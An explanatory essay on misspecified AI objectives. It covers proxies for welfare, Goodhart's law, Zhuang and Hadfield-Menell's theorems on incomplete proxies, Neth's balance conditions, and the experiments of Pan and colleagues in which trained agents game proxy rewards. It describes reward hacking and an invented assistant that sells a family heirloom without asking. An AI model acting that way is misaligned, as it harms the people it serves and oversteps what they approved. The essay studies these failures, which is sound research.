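# Misspecified objectives: proxies for human welfare that omit values people hold

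## What a proxy for welfare is and what it can leave out

People who try to make others better off nearly always work towards something they can measure, such as income for governments or clicks for websites. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that someone optimises in place of what they actually care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Neth also grants that proxies help people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. But when a proxy leaves out something people value, a choice can score well and still be one that the people concerned would reject.

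In an invented example, a family gives an AI assistant access to its accounts and tells it to raise the household's wealth. The assistant moves idle savings into an account with better interest, cancels a gym membership and sells an exercise bike that nobody rides. Everyone is pleased. Then it sells a ring to a collector for £1,500. The family's insurer had valued the ring at £1,200, so household wealth goes up by £300. But its owner is furious. The ring had belonged to their grandmother, and they would not have sold it at that price, or perhaps at any price.

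The *true objective* is everything the people concerned care about in an outcome, whether or not anyone can write it down. For this family, it includes money, the ring's tie to a dead grandmother, and probably much that nobody in the house has ever put into words. The proxy is household wealth. The tie to the grandmother is an *unmentioned attribute*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) for something people value that the proxy does not depend on. One can check for such an attribute by comparing a world with the ring in the drawer to one with £1,200 in cash there instead and everything else the same. The proxy has the same value in both, but the owner does not think they are equally good.

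AI researchers mostly meet this problem in training. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, and *reward misspecification* is a difference between that reward and what the designers or users want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, explain that real tasks have many aims, often in conflict, so designers settle for a reward that is easier to measure or optimise. The family's assistant got its objective from a sentence rather than from training, but the mismatch is similar. How much it matters depends partly on what the assistant can do unsupervised. If the assistant could only have suggested selling the ring, the family would have refused. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn that more autonomy brings more potential for accidents from misspecified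 instructions.

*Overoptimisation* means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it lower the true objective. For the family, that point lies somewhere between the exercise bike and the ring. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. At first this does help research. Later, with time running short, the staff flood the journals with variations on one paper, and the count keeps climbing while the research gets worse. (A department or a family can be past the turning point and still be better off than when it started. The extra interest on the savings may be worth more to the family than the ring was. It would still have done better to stop earlier.)

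An order may also affect people other than the person who gave it. An essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva describes a hypothetical assistant that goes to the pharmacy for its user's medicine. The user presumably wants it to pay and wait in line, but even if the user didn't care, the pharmacist and the other customers would.

### Three theories of welfare and their measures

Welfare, or well-being, is narrower than the true objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good *for* a person, and distinguishes it from moral and aesthetic value. The ring's owner might want to keep the ring because of a promise to her grandmother, whether or not keeping it does her any good. Even a perfect measure of her welfare would then omit something she cares about. Real measures are far from perfect, and what they omit depends on which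 theory of welfare they fit. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The natural way to measure this is to ask people how they feel, as psychologists do with self-reports and daily questionnaires. But hedonists disagree about what to count. Jeremy Bentham counted a pleasure's duration and intensity, and John Stuart Mill added its quality, which a single score from zero to ten does not record separately. People who think something besides feeling matters have a larger objection, because a happiness score leaves it out entirely.

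On desire theories, a person does well to the extent that they get what they want. These theories owe much of their current standing to a measurement problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices reveal and money can measure. Income, market value and willingness to pay all come from this idea, as do clicks, if a click counts as a small choice. But these measures can differ greatly from what the theory counts as welfare. The market price of a ring, for example, reflects what buyers want and leaves out how much the owner wants it, which is what matters for the owner's welfare. Wealth is even further from the theory because, as Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) puts it, wealth is valuable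 only as a means to something else.

Surveys of life satisfaction don't fit neatly into either of these two families. The Stanford article suggests that many people who use them assume some kind of hedonism. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction theories* argues instead that a life satisfaction theory is really a desire theory, about a person's desires for their life as a whole. The second reading seems to fit a question such as "how satisfied are you with your life?" better, since someone can answer "very" on a miserable afternoon. The survey result alone doesn't show which theory's idea of welfare it measures.

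The remaining family, objective list theories, holds that certain things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for people without being merely pleasure or satisfied desire. Researchers tend to measure these items separately, and the measures of health are the best developed. Quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with state of health, roughly measure how healthy a person is, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* notes that analysts often use them as indicators of welfare in general. Health is plausibly only one part of welfare. Philosophers have a standard way to challenge a list, which goes back to Aristotle. If someone claims that welfare consists only of friendship and pleasure, they show that knowledge also makes people better off, so the list is incomplete. Looking for an attribute that a reward function omits is the same kind of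 search. The common objection to objective list theories is that they are élitist, because they can count an item as good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it.

The three families of theory can lead to different judgments about selling the ring. A hedonist could approve of the sale if the owner would get over it in a week and enjoy spending the £300. The sale looks bad on a desire theory because the owner wanted to keep the ring and no longer can. A list theorist has to decide whether ties to dead relatives belong on the list. We can say that the proxy omitted something the owner cares about without choosing among these theories, but we need to settle on one before saying that the omission made the owner worse off.

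### Omitted values, wrong weights and mere correlates

A proxy can be faulty in other ways. Neth separates three cases, and the household can illustrate each of them.

The proxy may depend on only some of the things that matter, as household wealth does. This is omission.

A proxy may include the right values but give them the wrong weights. Suppose the true objective is αx + βy, where x is money and y is keepsakes, and nobody knows the weights α and β. A designer might simply use x + y. An assistant with this objective would give some value to a keepsake such as a ring, but perhaps far too little, and might still sell it. Mathematically, an omission is the limiting case in which a weight is zero, but in practice the two errors need different repairs. A designer can adjust a weight that is already in the formula, but someone has to notice that a term is missing before it can be added.

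The proxy may also be something nobody values but that tends to accompany what people do value. The family could tell the assistant to raise the family's credit score because prosperous households have high ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) formally defines this case by requiring the proxy and the true reward to correlate over the situations that some ordinary baseline behaviour produces, such as typical human driving. The two may differ by any amount in situations that the baseline rarely or never reaches, and optimising the proxy tends to lead to those situations.

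Pan and colleagues classify misspecified proxies differently. They also have a category for wrong weights. Their second category, "ontological" misspecification, covers proxies that use a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as the average speed of cars in place of commuting time. Their third, "scope", covers proxies that measure only part of the relevant area. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on its highways may push traffic onto local streets. Scope errors seem to be omissions too, since the proxy leaves out what happens on the local streets. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic policy that ignores political cost as "ontological", although on Neth's division it is clearly an omission. The categories therefore overlap, and a single proxy can have all of these faults.

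Omission is the main subject from here on. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) found that leaving terms out of a reward does not usually give a proxy that is safe to increase. They had considered the hope that omission is the mildest of the faults because a narrow objective leaves everything outside it alone.

### Goodhart's law and Russell's remark

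The best-known statement of the general problem is Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern; the British economist Charles Goodhart meant his original remark as a joke. His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018; second edition 2025) describes its origin. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to guide policy, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

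*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other, but it does not follow that every proxy turns harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that hard optimisation of a proxy stays useful when extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error between goal and proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. The outcome also depends on how capable the optimiser is. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent with a limited proxy brings about catastrophe, while an agent with tightly constrained capabilities can use a limited proxy to improve on the present.

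Goodhart's explanation also depends on people changing their behaviour once someone sets a target, but nobody gamed anything in the case of the ring. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a mechanism that fits omission more closely in a comment reproduced in the Duck of Minerva essay. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat.

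Why extremes, rather than some harmless drift? Because the variables compete for the same money, time and space, and an omitted variable puts nothing on the other side of the scale. The collector paid £300 over the insurer's figure, but £1 over would have been enough. The same goes for the photograph albums, if anyone will buy them, and for every free evening that a family member could spend on paid overtime. Each trade is a gain by the proxy, however small, so the assistant has no reason to stop while there is anything left to trade. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this.)

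Russell limits his claim with the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to his remark, objects that the claim is not obviously true of every objective. It is likely to hold when the objective is to maximise or minimise something. "Keep about £20,000 in the bank" would put the ring at much less risk than "raise our wealth". But the reply also warns that modest targets can be risky, because in an uncertain world a system can always do a little better at holding a number steady by taking more control over whatever might disturb it.

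### When a refusal is evidence of an omitted value

If the true objective includes things that nobody can write down, there is no complete list to compare the proxy with. Evidence of an omission has to come from how people respond to the choices the proxy favours. They may refuse a choice beforehand, protest when they find out about it, or agree to it and regret it later. All three count here as rejecting the choice.

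A rejection is evidence, but not proof, that the proxy left something out, because the person may be mistaken about their own good. Russell, writing on Edge, calls humans "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, and real suffering for anyone who goes without. Someone already on this drug would fight to keep the supply because they were addicted, so their resistance would be poor evidence that a doctor who wanted to end the addiction had overlooked something valuable. Time helps to distinguish such mistakes from real omissions in the proxy, as does asking what the person wants for their life as a whole.

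The person may also be badly informed. The Stanford article describes an orphan, trained as a monk from the earliest age, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery. He has no conception of either life, so his refusal is weak evidence about how good they would be for him. The obvious test is to supply the facts and ask again. If the ring's owner thinks the collector will melt the ring down, and then learns that he will put it in a museum under her grandmother's name, her answer might change. But this test doesn't settle every case. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all the options and still wants, above all, to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. No further fact will change her mind, and philosophers disagree about whether the life she wants is the best one for her. She still cares about it, so a proxy with no place for it omits part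 of the true objective.

An owner may also refuse an offer as a bargaining tactic. Even if she would happily take £1,500 for the ring, she has a reason to refuse it if a refusal might bring £2,000. Making the offer final removes that reason, so an owner who was only bargaining will sell. Raising the offer does little to distinguish her from an owner who is attached to the ring, because the attached owner may also accept £5,000. Her acceptance would show that she had a price for the ring and that it was far above the market price.

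Even a sincere and well-informed rejection can mislead us about which value the proxy omitted. The owner may be angry mainly because nobody asked her. In that case the missing value is her say over her own belongings, and an assistant that learned only "do not sell rings" would still sell her piano without asking. Regret can also mislead. If she regrets the sale only because the price of gold doubled the following month, she regrets losing money, which the proxy already counted.

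People's reasons for refusing matter as well as the refusal itself. The best evidence that a proxy omits something people value is a person who still refuses when the offer is final and the facts are known, and who gives a reason that the proxy does not contain. A reader of the Duck of Minerva essay suggested asking more directly whether the user, or the community, would judge a particular action acceptable in its context. That avoids the need for a complete formula, but people can only judge actions they know about, so they may fail to object because they haven't yet found out what happened.

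## A mathematical model of an objective that omits some values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their version of Russell's remark in a simple mathematical model of a person who gives a machine an incomplete objective. The model ignores nearly everything about real people and machines, but one can use it to determine exactly when an omission does harm and to calculate how much harm it does in a particular case.

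### The parts of the model

The model describes the state of the world as a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that the person cares about. For the family with the ring, the list might begin with money, keepsakes and free evenings. A function *U* turns the list into one number, the true utility, which is that state's score on the true objective. Increasing any attribute raises *U* if the others stay the same.

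Resources are limited, so many states are impossible. A second function, *C*, gives the cost of a state minus the available budget, and a state is feasible only if *C* is zero or less. Every attribute costs something, so increasing any attribute also raises *C*. Each attribute also has a lower bound. For instance, the family can't own fewer than zero keepsakes.

The person can't change the world directly and has to work through a robot, which here means any AI system. They give it a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the rest are the unmentioned attributes. The robot moves the world from its initial state along a continuous path of feasible states, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the robot works. The model also has no chance or uncertainty, so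 a lack of information never stops the robot from raising the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why a proxy might omit attributes by comparing it to a contract. People write incomplete contracts because they make mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce, and because thinking through every contingency takes too much work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had already studied how incomplete measurement affects human workers, and proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

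*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their framework to AI systems and argues that *J* will fall further behind *L* as a system gets more tools. The number of ways the system's work can be good or bad grows with the number of combinations of tools, but evaluators add checks at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share of quality they check shrinks towards zero. The argument depends on its premise about combinations, which the paper takes as an axiom.

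### Why unmentioned attributes end at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 is that if the robot's path settles at some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose the family's assistant is maximising wealth and has settled on a final state in which somebody still has a free evening. If the assistant takes ten minutes away from that evening, the proxy stays the same because it doesn't depend on free time, but the cost of the state goes down because every attribute has a cost. The assistant can then use the saving to increase wealth slightly. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than the final one, which contradicts the assumption that the assistant had settled. The same argument works for any unmentioned attribute that is still above its lower bound.

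Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the harm to the combination of an incomplete objective and shared resources. The proof needs both conditions, because taking ten minutes from a free evening would lower the score if the proxy counted free evenings, and would not raise it if evenings and money came out of separate budgets. Hadfield-Menell also points out that no malice is involved, since the system cannot detect the difference between its objective and the true one.

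The assumption about shared resources is stronger than it may look. It means that every attribute is a net drain on everything else, and many things people value are not like that. A wage earner who never sleeps will soon lose the job, so an assistant that maximised household wealth would protect some of the earner's sleep, simply because sleep brings in money. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this case, since cutting sleep to nothing would lose money rather than free it. (The assistant would still cut sleep to whatever amount earned the most, and the earner might want a good deal more than that.)

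The theorem is also more general than the model it comes from. Neth points out that the proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to increase in the proxy's attributes. The theorem therefore covers a proxy that nobody values. If people care only about *x*, and the robot maximises *y* because the two have usually gone together, the robot ends up minimising *x*.

This does not yet show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it "may not even be suboptimal". A family that hardly cared about keepsakes might be best off selling them all. Whether reducing the unmentioned attributes to their minimum is harmful depends on how much they matter and what the robot gets in exchange.

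### A recommender that optimises two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is represented by a number, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

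The system begins with a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 3, 6 and 6, and that none can go below zero. True utility is 16. The squares add up to 82, which is below the budget, so the system can at first raise revenue and engagement without lowering the other two. After that, further increases require lowering diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible path, in which both fall equally.

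| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Slack used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this path, the system reaches the best possible utility, 20, but continues because the proxy is only at 10 and can still rise to 14.14. For a long time afterwards, the users and designers are still better off than at the start. They become worse off than at the start only at the very end, where the proxy rises by 0.14 and diversity and well-being together fall by 2.

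Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with a quantity they call *sensitivity*. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this takes. In the recommender, each unit of any attribute adds one unit of utility, but because of the squares, each further unit takes more resources than the last. An attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start this is 1/2 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so a small amount of resources adds six times as much utility when spent on revenue. When revenue is at 7 and diversity is at 1, the sensitivities are 1/14 and 1/2, so moving resources from diversity to revenue loses seven times as much utility as it gains. The proxy omits diversity, so the transfer raises the proxy's value in both cases.

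### Theorem 2 and compactness

The harm in the recommender example is limited, since the designers end up less than two points below where they started. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy must end at or below that level if the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough and a condition called compactness holds. They also prove that if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

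The condition applies to the states that the budget allows, ignoring the lower bounds. For every level of utility, the set of these states that are at least that good must be *compact*, which for points in ordinary space means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this loosely as meaning that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

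Neth gives an example with two attributes. Let *x* be happiness and *y* be beauty, let true utility be *x* + *y*, and let the budget be 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Each extra unit of happiness uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The budget sets no lower limit on beauty, but even if beauty fell indefinitely and used almost none of the budget, happiness could never rise above about 4.32, because 2^4.32 is roughly 20. Any state with a utility of at least 1 must therefore have beauty above about −3.3. The set of such states is therefore bounded, and the same is true for any other minimum level of utility.

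A robot that maximises happiness alone pushes beauty to its lower bound. If that bound is 0, happiness and true utility both end at about 4.25. If it is −1, happiness rises to 4.29 and true utility falls to 3.29. If it is −100, happiness is 4.32 and true utility is about −96. Lowering the bound from 0 to −100 therefore loses 100 units of beauty and gains less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, but the robot's proxy score still rises because it measures only happiness.

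The proof of the theorem generalises this. The feasible states with at least the chosen utility form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can take a little from an attribute the proxy omits and use it to increase one the proxy counts, provided the lower bound leaves room. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so a robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must eventually leave the set. Because the robot can only enter feasible states, utility must then be below the chosen level.

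Neth gives an example in which compactness fails, with a budget of *x* + *y* ≤ 5, a true utility of *x* + 2*y*, and *y* as the proxy. Each unit of *y* replaces one unit of *x* and is worth twice as much, however much has already been exchanged. The robot minimises *x*, as Theorem 1 implies, and this happens to be what the person would want. If the proxy were *x* instead, the robot would minimise *y* and, with lower bounds of zero, end with a utility of 5 where 10 was possible.

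The two worlds differ in whether returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds under three conditions: as an attribute grows, its sensitivity never increases and tends to zero; utility and cost are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute; and a further unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount. Diminishing returns are common in ordinary life. The requirement of separate contributions is harder to accept, because it rules out attributes that are worth more in combination, such as a good meal and somebody to share it with. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a world that breaks them may still be compact.

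### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why optimising a proxy goes wrong.

It is too weak because compactness alone doesn't imply any harm. Suppose again that the values are happiness and beauty, with lower bounds of zero. A world that starts at (3, 3) has a utility of 6, and maximising happiness lowers this to 4.25. A world that starts at (2, 2) has a utility of 4, and the same robot with the same proxy raises this to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second the lower bound on beauty stops the robot before it can do more damage. The theorem's proviso about lower bounds excludes the second case, but that case is a counterexample to the looser summary Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give beside a diagram of the model, that a single fixed proxy "reliably leads to the human actor losing utility" compared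 with the initial state.

(Even the world that starts at (2, 2) suffers from overoptimisation. If the robot first uses up the slack in the budget, it reaches happiness 4 and beauty 2, a utility of 6. Then it gives up both remaining units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness.)

Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every true utility function that has a lowest possible value. Suppose that value is −50. The set of states with a utility of at least −50 is then everything the budget allows. Because the condition ignores lower bounds on the attributes, this set extends to infinity as attributes fall, so it isn't compact and the condition fails. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Unbounded utilities also cause trouble for theories of choice under uncertainty, which is a reason to prefer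 bounded ones.

Neth rescales the utility *x* + *y* to the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, so the best state is still the one with happiness and beauty both at about 3.32. The robot still goes to a corner instead, and utility still falls, from 0.998 at the start (3, 3) to 0.986 at the end. But compactness, which held before the rescaling, now fails. A condition for harm probably shouldn't depend on which of two numerical scales we use for the same preferences.

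Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a partial defence. Their theorem is about arbitrarily large losses, which are impossible if utility has a lowest value, so a condition that guarantees them has to exclude bounded utilities. Neth's objection works better against using compactness to explain ordinary harm, where a person ends up somewhat worse off than before. The recommender and the sale of the ring involve this kind of harm, and explaining it requires a different condition.

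### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in the robot's final state, so if Minimal Balance holds, that state doesn't maximize true utility.

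Happiness and beauty satisfy Minimal Balance, because the best state has beauty at 3.32 and the robot ends with beauty at zero. The condition would fail if people cared about beauty only a hundredth as much as happiness. Even the first bit of beauty would then require giving up more happiness than it was worth, so the best feasible state would have no beauty, and a robot that maximised happiness would reach that state. Compactness still holds in this altered example, so compactness doesn't imply Minimal Balance.

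Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. Each attribute is like a person in a group that is dividing a fixed stock of resources, and the proxy is like the deal that some of them would reach without the others. Minimal Balance then means that the best deal for the whole group would leave something for at least one of the absent people. This seems reasonable if the absent people stand for important things like health or friendship, but if they stand for trifles, the best deal might well leave them nothing.

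Falling short of the best possible world is a weak objection, however, because the robot may still improve people's lives. Neth's other condition, *Actual Balance*, therefore compares the result with the starting point. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1 the robot will minimise that attribute, so it must leave people worse off than they were at the start.

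This condition distinguishes the two starts in the happiness example. With no beauty, the highest feasible utility is 4.25. The start at (3, 3) is better than that, so Actual Balance holds and harm is certain. The start at (2, 2) is worse, so the condition fails. A crude proxy is therefore more dangerous to people whose situation is already fairly good and well rounded. Neth thinks the real world is usually rounded enough, and compares the idea to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to tear down a fence until you know why it was put up. That seems right for a family in a comfortable house, but less obviously so for one that can't pay for food, for whom maximising household income could be an improvement even if it ignored everything else.

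Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also happen without it, as in the recommender example. Suppose well-being is at zero and the other three attributes are equal, at about 5.77 each. True utility is then about 17.3, higher than the starting value of 16. The same is true if diversity is at zero instead, so neither unmentioned attribute meets the condition and Actual Balance fails. The recommender still ends at a true utility of 14.1, because it minimises both attributes at once, while the condition considers them one at a time. A looser version would compare the start only with states in which every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound. The recommender satisfies that version, since 14.1 is the highest true utility possible with both at zero, and together with Theorem 1 that version implies harm. Neth's informal gloss, that minimising all the features outside the proxy would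 make things worse, is closer to the looser version.

Both balance conditions also require less of the utility function than Compactness does. Compactness depends on the numerical scale, as the sigmoid example shows. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, and Neth adds that this ordering need not be complete. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best. Someone who doubts that one number can measure everything a family cares about may still agree that no amount of money would make up for losing every keepsake, friend and free evening.

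### How much a proxy costs

The conditions only establish whether there is a loss. Neth defines two measures of its size. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting utility minus the true utility the proxy leads to, and it is negative when the proxy has made things better.

In the happiness example, the highest feasible utility is 6.64, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 from either starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). For the recommender, the ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 1.9.

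The ideal loss gives a rule for deciding whether to use a proxy at all. If finding out and measuring everything that matters reduces utility by no more than the ideal loss, people would do better to measure it all and maximise true utility directly. In the example of happiness and beauty, this is worth doing if it reduces utility by up to 2.4. Nobody can calculate the ideal loss without knowing the true utility function, which is what they were using a proxy to avoid working out, but they may be able to make a rough guess. A hospital that measures only waiting times might not know how much it is losing, but still have good reason to think that asking patients about their pain would be worth the cost of a survey.

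### When harm comes, and from which proxies

The theorems describe where the robot ends up, but neither paper derives how long it takes to get there. The model's time variable only orders the states, so one unit could be a second or a century. Neth quotes Keynes's line that "in the long run we are all dead" and says any result about speed would need further assumptions about the robot's path.

In the recommender example, the harm depends heavily on the path the system takes. On the path in the table, true utility is still at its starting level when the proxy has reached 99 per cent of its maximum. A system that was slightly worse at optimising, or was switched off in time, would have done no net harm. Both papers consider such remedies. But the model also allows a wasteful robot that cuts diversity and well-being to zero at once while raising revenue from 1 to 1.1. The proxy would rise by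 a tenth of a point, and true utility would drop from 16 to 4.1. The theorems don't establish which of these a real system would resemble.

A real robot may also never reach the end of its path. In the model, only the robot changes the world. Neth grants that other forces might keep a robot from minimising everything its proxy omits, although it would be unwise to count on them. The robot's capability also matters, as it does in the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which has no attributes and no budget. The baseline there is an agent that knows nothing, such as a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but doing little damage. A catastrophe is a result well below that baseline. The paper also comments that earlier catastrophic scenarios, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, left it unclear whether people could easily avoid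 them. In its own model, people could not avoid catastrophe just by specifying the objective better, because a safe objective would require an impractically large amount of information.

An incomplete proxy does not always do harm, even when optimisers push it to its limit. If the recommender's designers had left out only well-being, one of the four attributes, instead of both well-being and diversity, the system would have ended at a utility of 17.3, which is better than the start rather than worse. This result depends entirely on the numbers in the example, and a different starting point or budget could change it.

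Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding every missing attribute to the proxy isn't enough. They study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. When the set of feasible states is bounded, any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the highest-scoring state under some such proxy. In their example, the possible proxies for a restaurant's AI system all increase with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but one of them still leads the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

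In the recommender example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but counts revenue twice as much as each of the others leads to a true utility of 18.9, close to the best possible. If the proxy counts revenue a hundred times as much, true utility ends at 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 reached when the proxy left out diversity and well-being. So a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them very badly can do more harm than one that omits some. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies of this kind exist. They note that estimating how often training would produce one requires specifying how likely each possible proxy is, which their model doesn't do.

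## Simulated agents trained on incomplete rewards

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes its proxy as high as possible, but the model doesn't specify how. Real AI systems often learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The learning system, called an agent, has a *policy*, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. At first the policy may be little better than random. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. After many such steps, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more total reward more likely, and the process repeats. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designers want. If two outcomes earn the same reward, training doesn't favour either, even if the designers would find one appalling.

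The harm from an incomplete reward is usually hard to measure, because nobody has a complete one to compare it with. In a simulator, researchers can write two reward functions, train the agent on one, and use the other, called the "true" reward, only to score the result.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents in four simulators on nine proxy rewards, each with a different fault. In the first simulator, the agent drives some of the cars on a road network, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In the second, it sets social distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, in a population based on that of Austin, Texas. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or keeps the restrictions on a five-stage scale. The third is Riverraid, an old Atari game about flying a plane over a river.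 In the fourth, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
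| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable and compared their proxy and true rewards. They mostly enlarged the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. Larger agents tended to earn more proxy reward, and with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. In Riverraid, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement appears in the table as harmless, but with longer training the true reward rose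 and then fell.

Average speed is a sensible-sounding proxy for traffic that can fail because it can rise when a car stops. Small agents on a highway on-ramp slowed the other traffic slightly and merged. Larger agents stopped on the ramp and stayed there. As an invented example, suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten do 50 miles an hour. If it stops, the other nine do 60 and the average is 54, which is 8 per cent higher, although the tenth car never leaves the ramp. There is little middle ground between merging and stopping, which may be why the change between small and larger agents was so abrupt.

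Ignoring political cost is the clearest omission of the nine. The larger agents imposed strict rules earlier than the smaller ones, when intensive-care wards still showed little sign of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger agents did well on everything the proxy included. Pan and colleagues judge the policy worse because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest, but someone less worried about unrest could reasonably prefer it.

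In the diabetes case, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk of an acute episode of low blood sugar, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, which matters a great deal to a patient without much money. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit for such an episode at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, a treatment plan that uses ten more units a day costs an extra $1,168 a year, and it saves money overall only if it prevents at least 0.87 emergency visits a year. The larger agents lowered the patient's risk, but they used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more in total.

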